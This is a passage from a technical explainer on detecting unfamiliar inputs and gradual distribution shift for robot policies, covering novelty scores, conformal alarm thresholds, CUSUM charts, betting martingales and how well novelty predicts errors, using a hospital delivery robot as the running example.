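A new image has the embedding A = (9, 9). It points in exactly the same direction as (6, 6), so its best cosine similarity is (54 + 54)/(12.73 × 8.49) = 1, the highest possible. But D² = 9/8 + 16/0.5 = 33.1, so D is about 5.8, while all four reference points have a D of 1.4. By cosine similarity A is perfectly familiar, and by Mahalanobis distance it is four times as far out as anything in the reference set. A second new point, B = (0, 5), has the opposite pattern:

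| Point | Largest cosine similarity | Smallest cosine similarity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5), in the reference set | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| A = (9, 9), new | 1.00 | 0.92 | 5.8 |
| B = (0, 5), new | 0.93 | 0.45 | 2.1 |

Neither score is right in general. It depends on whether the length of an embedding carries information that matters for the task.

The table includes the smallest similarities because of a formula in *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025). The robot arm in that paper uses cosine similarity to decide when to ask an expert for help, and it treats an observation as normal if the score is above a threshold. As printed, the score is the minimum similarity over the training set, so a normal observation must resemble even the training observation it resembles least. In the table, the reference point (2, 5) would score 0.75 and the new point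 A 0.92, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject an image from the reference set. The minimum is probably a slip, since it would be correct for a distance, and the abstract refers to the "most similar" training observations. Anyone who reuses the formula should take the maximum.

### Where Mahalanobis distance goes wrong

The distance works best when the reference embeddings form one bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, but test data often don't. The warehouse runs were at 300–500 lux or 20–40 lux, with nothing in between. If light level were the only number in the embedding, and the runs were spread evenly within each band, the mean would be 388 lux and the standard deviation 87. An untested level of 160 lux would then score 2.6, making it appear more familiar than a tested level of 30 lux, which would score 4.1.

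Giving each cluster its own centre fixes this. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed the score for neural-network features in image classifiers, with one centre per class. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) gives the full rule, which computes the squared distance Dₖ to each class centre μₖ, using one covariance matrix for all classes, and flags the image if the smallest Dₖ exceeds a threshold. With one centre for bright runs and one for dim runs, 30 lux scores 0 and 160 lux scores 2.3 (as an unsquared distance). A policy has no classes, so its engineers would have to choose the groups, perhaps by lighting or by stage of the task.

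Long embeddings cause a different problem. In the spill-wiping task that Xu and colleagues gave their robot, an observation has 6,732 numbers, so its covariance matrix would have about 22.7 million distinct entries to estimate. With too little data, some combinations of numbers never vary in the reference set, and Σ has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this happens often with the 2018 method, and that the usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to every direction in which the reference data never varied, so a change purely in such a direction doesn't affect the score, even though the reference data contain no such change.

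*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) instead adds a small constant λ to each variance, which makes the matrix invertible. The purpose is numerical stability, but it also gives any change in a direction with no previous variation a very large weight, 1/λ. Overweighting such changes is the better error for a safety monitor.

Another refinement, Mahalanobis++, scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the distance. According to *MahaVar* (2026), which builds on Mahalanobis++, this helps the embeddings fit the Gaussian assumption. In the worked example, the scaling would also give A and (6, 6) the same position, which would remove the warning.

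### Scores that need a trained network

**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder consists of one network that compresses an image x into a short code and another that rebuilds an image x̂ from the code. Engineers train both networks on familiar images only and expect them to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so they use the error ‖x − x̂‖² as the score. Computing the score takes one pass through both networks.

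Averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small unfamiliar object. Suppose the squared error is 0.01 for a familiar pixel and 0.25 for a pixel on a drip stand. If the stand fills 1% of the image, the average error rises from 0.01 to only 0.0124, and a patch of unusual carpet could raise it by the same amount. An autoencoder may also rebuild an unfamiliar image well if the image is simple, such as a blank wall.

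*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) applies the idea to actions. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step, so a monitor can add noise to a finished action, have the policy remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. Each reconstruction takes roughly as long as planning the action, which may be too slow for a moving robot.

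**Learned density.** A density model estimates how probable an observation is, and the score is −log p(x). Flow matching is one way to train such a model. It teaches a network f to carry observations along straight lines into random noise. For an observation O and a noise sample Z, the point a fraction s of the way along is O[s] = O + s(Z − O), and the training makes f(O[s], s) ≈ Z − O. To get the exact probability of O, the computer would also have to track how the flow stretches space on the way, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues avoid this by following the flow from the new observation to its noise estimate Ẑ and scoring that:

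s(O) = ‖Ẑ‖²

A familiar observation should come out as ordinary noise. In two simulated tasks, Square and Can, that noise is a list of 274 numbers whose squares should add up to about 274, give or take 23. A much larger or much smaller sum is suspicious, but the score rates a much smaller one as very familiar.

The paper's appendix replaces the full path from O to Z with a single step, Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), which takes less computation but measures something different. At the start of the path, the network must predict Z from O alone. If the noise in training was independent of O, as is usual, the best prediction of Z is its average, which is zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore give familiar observations a score near 0, whereas the paper's reasoning implies a score near 274, the value for ordinary noise. The score can still be useful because the network's predictions will tend to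 be worse on unfamiliar data, but it then measures prediction error more than probability.

Computing this score took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 possible action plans. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the hospital robot would travel 6 cm in 0.04 seconds and over 2 m in 1.45 seconds.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) makes the density conditional, scoring the current image given the preceding images and the actions commanded since then. This could catch changes that no single image shows. For example, each image of a polished corridor may look ordinary, but it is improbable that the corridor would keep moving past at speed just after the robot was commanded to brake. However, the score can rise only after the robot has started to slide.

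**Random network distillation.** This score uses two networks and needs no probabilities. Engineers fill a target network g with random numbers and never train it. They then train a predictor network f to copy the target's outputs on familiar data. The novelty score is the copying error:

s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The predictor was trained on familiar inputs, so its error on them is small, and its error on unfamiliar inputs should be larger. Researchers first used the method in reinforcement learning, to encourage an agent to explore new situations.

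In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) build both networks on the policy's frozen encoder, which lets them train the predictor on a small number of successful runs. They make the predictor slightly larger than the target, because one that is too small might copy the target poorly even on familiar data. They also add up the scores over a short window, because policies can often handle a brief oddity. Xu and colleagues feed in the planned action along with the observation, so their version can also react to an unusual action in an ordinary scene.

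Running two small networks takes little compute, and the robot doesn't have to store any reference images, which is convenient in a hospital. But new data won't necessarily produce a large error. If an unfamiliar input lies between familiar ones, such as a corridor at 160 lux, the predictor may interpolate well.

**Ensemble disagreement.** Engineers train M copies of a policy from different random starting points and measure how far their outputs πₘ(x) are from the average output π̄(x):

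s(x) = (1/M) Σ ‖πₘ(x) − π̄(x)‖²

The M copies of the model in an ensemble should agree where the training data determined the answer and differ elsewhere. Training and running them takes M times as much compute as a single model, which is partly why Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison. All the copies also learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

Drawing several actions from one policy and measuring their variance can save money, but Agia warns that this variance doesn't measure the model's lack of knowledge. A policy that has learned to pass a patient on either the left or the right will produce very different actions even in a familiar corridor.

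### The choice of representation

All of these scores can use raw pixels or embeddings, and this choice often matters more than the formula. If an encoder gives two images the same embedding, every formula will give them the same score.

Raw pixels retain all the detail in an image, including much that doesn't matter. If the robot turns by one degree, nearly every pixel changes, and the pixel distance between two views of the same corridor can be larger than that between an empty corridor and one with a patient in it.

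General image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 are trained on very large image collections. They are good at recognising kinds of objects, including many that were not in the robot's training data, so they are useful for detecting new content such as wheelchairs and drip stands. They also respond to content that doesn't affect the robot, such as a poster on the wall.

The policy's own encoder keeps the information that was useful for the policy's task. Römer and colleagues argue that anomalies in this embedding space are more indicative of failure than anomalies in the raw observations. The hospital's wallpaper may hardly affect the embedding, which is desirable, but a drip stand may hardly affect it either. If training never required the policy to represent thin metal poles, images with and without a pole can get nearly the same embedding, and the policy will then drive as if the pole weren't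 there while the novelty score stays low. A monitor built on the policy's encoder therefore misses what the encoder leaves out, much as Tesla's visibility check is limited by the cameras it shares with the driving system.

Gupta and colleagues show how much the choice of encoder can affect which observations count as similar. Their robot, trained on crumpled paper and sweets, sorted rubbish by sweeping it one way or the other. For an unfamiliar item, it looked up the most similar training observations and acted on those. With DINOv2, it matched a napkin to paper and swept it the right way, but with the policy's own embeddings it swept napkins in either direction. Across three new kinds of rubbish, success rates were only about 37% for DINOv2 and 33% for the policy's encoder, because items that look like paper don't always belong with it.

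In a VLA there is a further complication, because many of them generate actions from random noise, and the noise changes the features inside the network even when the scene stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues deal with this by always computing the features from one fixed noise sample. They take them from just before the last layer, where there is one list of numbers for each step s of the planned motion, and compute a separate mean and covariance for each step. The score is the largest squared distance:

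s(x) = max over s of (zₛ − μₛ)ᵀ (Σₛ + λI)⁻¹ (zₛ − μₛ)

This needs at most one extra pass through the model.

Dario and colleagues would not call such a score an out-of-distribution monitor. They reserve the term for methods that use only the input, because an odd pattern inside the model could come from an unusual scene or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly. That ambiguity is a drawback for someone checking whether the building has changed, but it may not matter to an engineer deciding whether to trust the next action. The general encoder and the policy's own encoder have different weaknesses, so a careful maker would compute a score with each.

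### The choice of reference set

A novelty score measures how much a scene differs from a reference set, such as the policy's training data or recordings from its evaluation. Papers on robot monitoring mostly use training data or a set of successful runs, since the goal is to predict failures. A score used to check whether a safety result still applies has to use the evaluation runs, because it needs to measure whether the scene resembles what the testers tested.

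If the hospital robot's policy was trained partly on hospital video, a ward would score as familiar compared with the training data but novel compared with the warehouse tests. Conversely, if the testers had included a smoke-filled aisle that was absent from the training data, smoke would be novel to the policy, but they would have direct evidence of how the robot behaves in it.

Training data can also be a poor match for what the robot sees in the same building. Many policies learn from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot, and the robot then drifts into positions that the person never visited. Agia found this problem with a different monitor, which checks whether successive action plans agree. That monitor raised significantly more false alarms when it was set up with demonstrations than with the policy's own successful runs.

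Agia's reference set for the embedding scores contains 50 successful runs per simulated task. It excludes runs in which the robot succeeded in an unacceptable way, such as by damaging the box it was closing. Leaving out failures makes sense for predicting failure, but a record of the evaluated environment should include failed runs, labelled as failures, because the testers did test those conditions. A close match to a failed run is a reason for alarm, but it doesn't indicate that the conditions are new.

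Agia also compares each reference image only with images from other runs. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if an image could match frames from its own run, the reference images would all look extremely familiar and every later image would look unfamiliar by comparison.

### Sensors other than cameras

The formulas work on any list of numbers, although most of the research on robot policies concerns images. Xu and colleagues mention sound and touch only as possible additions. Each sensor needs a suitable representation:

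- **Lidar** measures distance with laser pulses. Useful simple properties are the share of pulses that return no echo and the spread of measured distances. Glass doors and shiny floors can both send pulses astray, so the share of missing echoes may rise in a hospital even where the camera images look ordinary.
- **Force and touch** readings depend on what the robot is doing, so a monitor should score the difference between the measured force and the force expected for that movement and load. A Mahalanobis distance on these differences is cheap because there are only a few numbers.
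- **Sound** becomes a picture of loudness by pitch and time, which an encoder can process like an image. Wheels sound different on vinyl and on concrete, but a hospital is also full of harmless new noises.
- **Joint and wheel sensors** report positions and speeds. A wheel that turns faster than the robot is moving is a sign of slipping.

Three-dimensional data can show changes that are hard to detect in colour images. Agia gave the policies point clouds (sets of measured points in space) because a 5% increase in an object's size may not stand out in an ordinary image.

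Joining all the readings into one long list is convenient but risky. If a force sensor supplies 3 numbers and an image embedding supplies 512, all on the same scale, the force readings make up only 0.6% of the list and barely affect an ordinary distance between two lists. Learned scores can err in the other direction, and Xu and colleagues observed that theirs sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. It is safer to compute a separate score for each sensor, as the surgical-robot paper does for each camera view.

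Separate scores also help to tell a sensor fault from a new place. A greasy fingerprint raises the score of one camera, while a new ward should raise the scores of both cameras and perhaps the lidar. The timing of a jump in the score also helps, because a jump in the middle of a familiar corridor suggests a knocked camera, while one at a doorway suggests a different room. Xu and colleagues simulate a knock by raising one camera by 10 cm partway through a run, which would not affect the images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

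Independent position data can further narrow down the cause of a high image score. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and brightness to their runway images and left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged. If the position and attitude readings are normal but the image score is high, the aircraft is probably where it should be and something is wrong with the view. This doesn't distinguish fog outside from dirt on the lens, because the two can produce nearly the same image.

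The most direct way for a ground robot to check whether a high score comes from a sensor fault or a new place is to drive back to a place in the reference set. If the score stays high there, either the sensor or the old place has changed, and a second sensor can help determine which. A fault that affects every sensor at once, such as a bad software update, can still be mistaken for a new building. The robot is outside its evaluated environment whether the sensor or the place has changed, but the cause determines the remedy, such as cleaning a dirty lens or running new tests for a new ward.

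## Setting alarm thresholds and detecting gradual change

A novelty score needs a threshold before it can trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past scores so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, as long as new data resemble the old. If engineers instead pick a threshold by eye from a few recordings, they won't know how many false alarms to expect.

### A threshold from calibration runs

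Split conformal prediction, the usual version in robot monitoring, needs calibration runs that engineers keep separate from the reference set and use only to choose the threshold. Let n be the number of calibration runs and δ the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm during a run.

1. Compute the novelty score throughout each calibration run and keep the highest value from each.
2. Sort these n values from lowest to highest.
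3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Take the k-th value as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds it.

Suppose the makers of the hospital robot use 200 of their 300 warehouse runs as the reference set and the other 100 for calibration. For δ = 1%, k is ⌈101 × 0.99⌉ = 100, so the threshold is the highest score in the 100 calibration runs.

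The rule works because a new run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking with the n calibration runs. Its score exceeds the k-th value only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, and the chance of that is at most δ. The scores don't need to follow any particular distribution.

But k can't be larger than n, so the lowest false-alarm rate that n runs can support is 1/(n + 1):

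| Calibration runs | Lowest false-alarm rate per run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 99 | 1.0% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Published work doesn't always stay within this limit. Römer and colleagues calibrate with 10 runs on each of their two real-robot tasks and average their results over ten settings of δ, from 10% down to 1%. Ten runs can support only the 10% setting. For the other nine, the rule requires the 11th of 10 values, so only an infinite threshold keeps the guarantee, and it never raises an alarm. They also train their novelty network on the calibration runs. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but report that sharing worked well. A network may give unusually low scores to runs it was trained on, which would make the threshold too low and false alarms too frequent.

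Even a correctly calculated threshold guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average over the calibration sets that the makers might have collected. With 99 runs and δ = 1%, there is a 13.5% chance (0.98⁹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 2%. The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Only 10 of the 300 warehouse runs were in dim aisles, so a monitor could raise false alarms in 30% of dim runs and in no bright ones and still have an overall rate of 1%.

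### Scores that rise and fall during a run

A single threshold works poorly if the score changes in a regular way during each run. For example, the robot's score might normally be about 2 in the aisles and 8 at the loading bay, where daylight comes in. The threshold then has to be above 8 to avoid false alarms at the bay, so the monitor will not flag a score of 7 in an aisle, even though that is far above normal there.

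Römer and colleagues use a method by Diquigiovanni and colleagues that lets the threshold vary with time. They split the calibration runs into two groups and use the first to compute the average score μ(t) at each time t. For each run i in the second group, with score ηᵢ(t), they find the largest deviation from that average:

Rᵢ = max over t of |ηᵢ(t) − μ(t)| / s(t)

Here s(t) is a scaling function that can widen the band at times when scores naturally vary more. Let q be the value of Rᵢ chosen by rank, as before. The threshold at time t is then μ(t) + q·s(t). This method is called functional conformal prediction because it treats the whole score curve of a run as one data point. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) fits a band of this kind to successful runs of a VLA.

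The band uses up calibration runs, because only the second group counts towards the limit. Splitting 50 runs evenly raises the lowest rate the engineers can support from 2.0% to 3.8%, and splitting 10 runs evenly raises it from 9.1% to 17%.

It also assumes that runs keep to a similar timetable. If a porter blocks the robot's way for 20 seconds, the monitor will compare the aisle where the robot still is with the band for the loading bay that comes next. For a delivery robot, engineers could avoid this by indexing the band by position on the route instead of time. Römer and colleagues observed more false alarms from time-dependent thresholds when a policy did its subtasks in a different order or at a different pace.

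They also tried a more sensitive threshold that treats each time step separately and makes no allowance for the number of steps. With their combined monitor, which raises an alarm only if both the observations and the planned actions look abnormal, the averages over five tasks were:

| Threshold | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% |
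| Time-varying band, conformal | 72% | 16% |
| Separate for each time step | 91% | 35% |

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, on average, at most a fraction δ of runs will have a false alarm while conditions match those of the calibration runs. In the results above, the target averaged 5.5%, yet both conformal thresholds produced false alarms at more than twice that rate. Römer and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds only in unaltered conditions. They had changed something, such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of a rope, in 1,090 of their 1,540 test runs. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *SAFECAST* that the thresholds of failure detectors for VLAs can become unreliable when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes.

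The guarantee doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a change. A monitor that ignores the cameras and draws a random number for each run would satisfy the guarantee at δ = 1%, but would miss 99% of changes. Calibration runs come from the familiar environment, so they can't show how high the score will go in an unfamiliar one. To estimate the miss rate, the makers would have to change the conditions themselves, for instance by dimming the warehouse lamps, and their estimate would apply only to the changes they tried.

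Once the robot is in the hospital, the false-alarm rate can take any value too. The new wallpaper might push every run over the threshold. A lack of alarms doesn't show that the guarantee still applies, because a monitor that can't detect the hospital's polished floors wouldn't raise any alarms about them either.

### Repeated looks and rare changes

Some monitors test every camera frame separately, which at 10 frames a second means 600 tests a minute. If each test had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a minute would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring frames look much alike, but even if there were effectively only one independent frame per second, the chance would be 45%.

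Taking the highest score in each run, as in step 1, solves this problem within a run, however strongly the frames are correlated. It requires new runs to be about as long as the calibration runs, because a 20-minute delivery gives the score more chances to reach a high value than a 5-minute one.

Another remedy is to add up the scores over a short sliding window, as Römer and colleagues do. Compared with using only the current time step, their window greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up all scores since the start of the run delayed detection much more. Römer and colleagues suspect that this method recognises failed runs mainly because those runs last longer. Engineers must recalibrate when they switch to a windowed score, and they should check whether the delay is acceptable. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.5 metres while it waits for a full one-second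 window.

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose a robot spends 1 hour in 1,000 outside its tested conditions, and its monitor detects 95% of those hours and has a 1% false-alarm rate in the others. In 100,000 hours of operation:

- 100 hours are outside the tested conditions, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them
- 99,900 hours are inside, and it raises a false alarm in 999 of them.

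Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. Improving the detection rate barely raises this share. Even with perfect detection, only 9.1% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would need to be about 0.1% per hour.

A second check helps much more. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the alarms that passed both checks would be correct. Two scores from the same camera won't be independent, so a light meter or a person would be a better second check. The 9% figure assumes that changes are rare. For a robot that has just moved from a warehouse to a hospital, nearly every hour is outside the tested conditions, so nearly every alarm is correct. Staff who have learned to ignore alarms in the warehouse should know this before the move.

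### One strange run or a changed environment

A patient carrying a large bunch of balloons can give the robot its highest novelty score of the year, even though the corridor will be back to normal the next day. Dust building up on the camera lens can raise the scores of all runs slightly, but might never make any single score stand out.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, argue that a single observation can't distinguish a rare event from a shifted distribution. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate produces an alarm in about 1 of every 100 ordinary runs. Five alarms in 100 runs would be much stronger evidence of a change than one, since the probability of five or more is about 0.3% if nothing has changed.

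The two problems need different responses. The robot may have to slow down immediately for the balloons, whatever the reason they are there, while a shift should lead someone to clean the lens or reconsider the test results. Luo and colleagues say their method is for decisions about later deployments, not for intervening during a run. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package, similarly treats monitoring a process over time as a separate task from screening individual outliers.

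### Two-sample tests and cumulative-sum charts

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent data with the reference data. For a single score, the hospital could subtract the average of the calibration runs from the average of last week's runs. To check whether chance could explain the difference, a computer pools all the runs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the difference for each split. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

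For whole embeddings, a common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) credits to Gretton and colleagues. It uses a function k(x, y) that is large when two embeddings are close together:

MMD² = average k within the reference set + average k within the recent set − 2 × average k between the sets

The result is near zero if recent images resemble reference images as much as the images in each set resemble one another. Such a test can detect new combinations of features even when each feature's average is unchanged. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) instead presents a test of whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same when the inputs may have changed. For a robot, that could be the relation between a braking command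 and stopping distance.

Two-sample tests suit occasional reviews better than continuous monitoring. A hospital that ran such a test daily at a 5% false-alarm rate would get a false alarm about every 20 days. Luo and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to use these tests on a stream of data without losing the false-alarm guarantee or wasting much of the evidence.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, works on a stream from the start. Let zₜ be the score of run t, measured in standard deviations above the reference average. The chart tracks

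Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − c)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a level h. The allowance c stops ordinary variation from adding up. With c = 0.5, four runs with scores of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 take the sum to 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. None of the four is unusual by itself, but the sum is growing.

If the scores follow a bell curve and h is 5, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 930 runs on average, or every 19 days for a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day. It detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 10 runs, and a rise of half that size after about 38. These figures also assume that the engineers know the true average and spread of the reference scores, which is optimistic with 100 calibration runs.

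### Betting that something has changed

A conformal test martingale makes fewer assumptions about the scores. It replaces each new score with p, the share of reference scores at or below it. If nothing has changed, p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The monitor can track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that scores have risen. After each run, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + η(p − ½), where η is the size of the bet. While nothing has changed, this factor averages 1, so the wealth is a martingale (a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value). By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Setting the alarm level at 100 therefore gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the robot's whole life, however often the monitor checks.

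With η = 1, a single run that scores above every reference run multiplies the wealth by only 1.5, so the balloons can't trigger an alarm. If p stays at 0.8, the factor is 1.3 each time and the wealth passes 100 after 18 runs. Nobody has to label the runs as safe or unsafe. (Related methods, such as the one in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), bet on observed errors instead.)

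Luo and colleagues built a version for robots that doesn't need a novelty score. They train a small network to guess which of two runs is new and which comes from a held-back reference set. If nothing has changed, the network can't do better than chance. Each correct guess multiplies the wealth by about 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so reaching an alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 runs. In a flight simulator, where a camera-guided aircraft taxied along a runway in gradually worsening conditions, the method warned up to 11 times sooner than an earlier martingale. It also raised an alarm before any failure in all their experiments, though this isn't guaranteed. With their fixed bet, the wealth tends to grow only if the network is right more than about 62% of the time. A drift that the network could recognise 60% of the time would usually go undetected, although the wealth could grow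 with a smaller bet.

### Keeping the reference fixed

Traditional conformal test martingales add each new observation to the reference set. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) points out that data from after a change then enter the reference set and make later data look normal. A hospital would create the same problem by recalibrating its monitor every month on the latest runs. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows an extreme case in which a harmful shift is present from the first observation. The martingales don't grow, because there are no data from before the shift to compare with.

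Shaer and colleagues keep the reference set fixed, which introduces a smaller problem. If the 100 calibration runs had slightly low scores by chance, ordinary new runs would look slightly high, and the gambler would profit even though nothing had changed. Their method therefore charges a fee on every bet. With n = 100 reference runs and 95% confidence, the simplest formula for the fee, √(ln(2/0.05)/2n), gives 0.136. The gambler then profits only if the average p is above 0.636 or below 0.364, which for bell-shaped scores requires a shift of about half a standard deviation. Smaller drifts would tend to go unnoticed however long the monitor ran. With 1,000 reference runs, the limit falls to about 0.15 standard deviations.

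*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids the penalty by calculating exactly how the next score's rank depends on the earlier ranks when nothing has changed. Its tests detected changes sooner than the method by Shaer and colleagues. But Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed calibration set limits the detection power of every method that makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, so a better betting strategy can't fully replace more test runs.

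They also found that a gambler who bets only on higher or lower scores makes no profit if the scores spread out around the same average, as might happen if some corridor lamps grew dimmer and others brighter. To detect this change, they give half the money to a second gambler, who bets on how far each score lies from the middle of the reference set.

Late changes also take longer to detect, because the fee drains the gambler's wealth throughout the normal period and the gambler has to win it back before an alarm is possible. In simulations in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026), the median delay of the method by Shaer and colleagues grew from 24 observations for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000 normal observations. Liu and colleagues divide the initial money among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each new observation, so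 the gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, this cut the median delay from 245 images to 51. The theory assumes one lasting change, so it doesn't directly cover slow drift, but the method was also faster in simulations of such drift.

Liu and colleagues prove that some extra delay is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay because it limits only how often false alarms occur, and it will eventually give one. For most hospitals the second kind of limit is probably more useful, since staff can investigate a false alarm every few weeks but can't accept a monitor that takes longer to detect changes each year. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) combines betting with this kind of limit and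 reports effective control with as few as 30 calibration examples. Its tests include data from a medical note-taking system but none from robots.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted martingale that adjusts to mild shifts in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful or extreme ones. This could spare the hospital many alarms about harmless changes, such as different wallpaper. But it seems risky for checking whether a safety result still applies, because the monitor might adjust to a long series of mild shifts that together take the robot far from the conditions in which it was tested.

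### Monitoring a fleet

A fleet collects evidence faster than a single robot. If 20 robots make 50 deliveries a day each, one CUSUM chart for all of them receives 1,000 scores a day. With h = 5, it would raise a false alarm almost daily, but raising h to 8 would bring this back to about one every 19 days. The chart would then detect a rise of half a standard deviation across the whole fleet after about 84 deliveries, or two hours.

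Pooling hides faults in individual robots. If one robot's scores rise by two standard deviations, the fleet average rises by only 0.1 standard deviations, which is well below the chart's allowance. Each robot therefore needs its own chart as well. With h = 8, these 20 charts together would add about one false alarm every 19 days.

All these sequential methods can raise false alarms when conditions follow a daily cycle, because their guarantees assume that the order of the runs carries no information. At night the robots make dozens of dim runs in a row, and the sum or the gambler's wealth can climb to the alarm level even if the mix of light and dark over a whole day matches the tests. The simplest remedy is to compare night runs only with dim test runs. The warehouse tests included only 10 dim runs, so the lowest false-alarm rate a conformal threshold could support at night is again 9%.

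## How well a change in appearance predicts unsafe behaviour

A well-set threshold limits how often ordinary runs trigger an alarm, but it doesn't show whether the runs that trigger one are dangerous. Testing that requires changing the conditions and recording alarms and failures together, which researchers have done with image classifiers, robot arms and aircraft landing software. Their results suggest that unfamiliar images predict fairly well which settings will lower a model's average performance, but are a poor guide to which particular images or runs will go wrong.

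### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for this. Even a perfect novelty detector would raise some needless alarms, because the model handles some unfamiliar images correctly, and it would miss the errors the model makes on familiar images.

The researchers simulated such a detector to see how large this problem is. They took three collections of small photographs and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine showed new kinds of objects, three had visible damage (extra brightness, blur or pixelation), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes that make a network fail. They used two networks for each pair, which gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which set every image came from, they could make the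 simulated detector always right and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

New kinds of objects are the easiest case, since a network with no class for frogs misclassifies every frog, so every alarm about one is justified. But in at least half of these scenarios the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar photographs. With damaged images and attacks, the detector missed more of the errors and rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

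The share of errors that a novelty detector catches depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network gets 7% of familiar images wrong and all unfamiliar ones. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect novelty detector catches about 93% of the errors. If only 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches about 13%, because most of the errors come from familiar images.

The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, was clearly the most cautious when they counted the network's errors that each monitor caught, but not when they counted the unfamiliar images that each caught. A maker who chooses a monitor from published results on detecting unfamiliar images could easily choose the wrong one.

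Novelty scores may still be useful. Guérin and colleagues describe two ways of grading a monitor, by whether it flags inputs unlike the training data ("out-of-distribution") or inputs the network gets wrong ("out-of-model-scope"), and engineers can grade the same score either way. They also made a simple change to the Outside-the-Box monitor, fitting it without the training images that the network gets wrong. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

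### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

A misclassified photograph of a frog harms nobody. Dario and colleagues ran a similar test on software with more at stake, a small network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They count the network as wrong on an image if it misses the runway, marks something that isn't one, or draws its box too inaccurately. (The area that the drawn box and the true box share has to be at least 70% of the area that they cover together.)

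They tested three monitors:

- The position monitor compares the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the specified approach, which allows, for example, distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of up to 10°.
- The appearance monitor is the one with limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.
- The internal monitor examines the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, and rejects an image if they fall outside the ranges that it recorded for correct detections.

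Three metrics describe the results, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted, so these two metrics add up to the network's error rate. Availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

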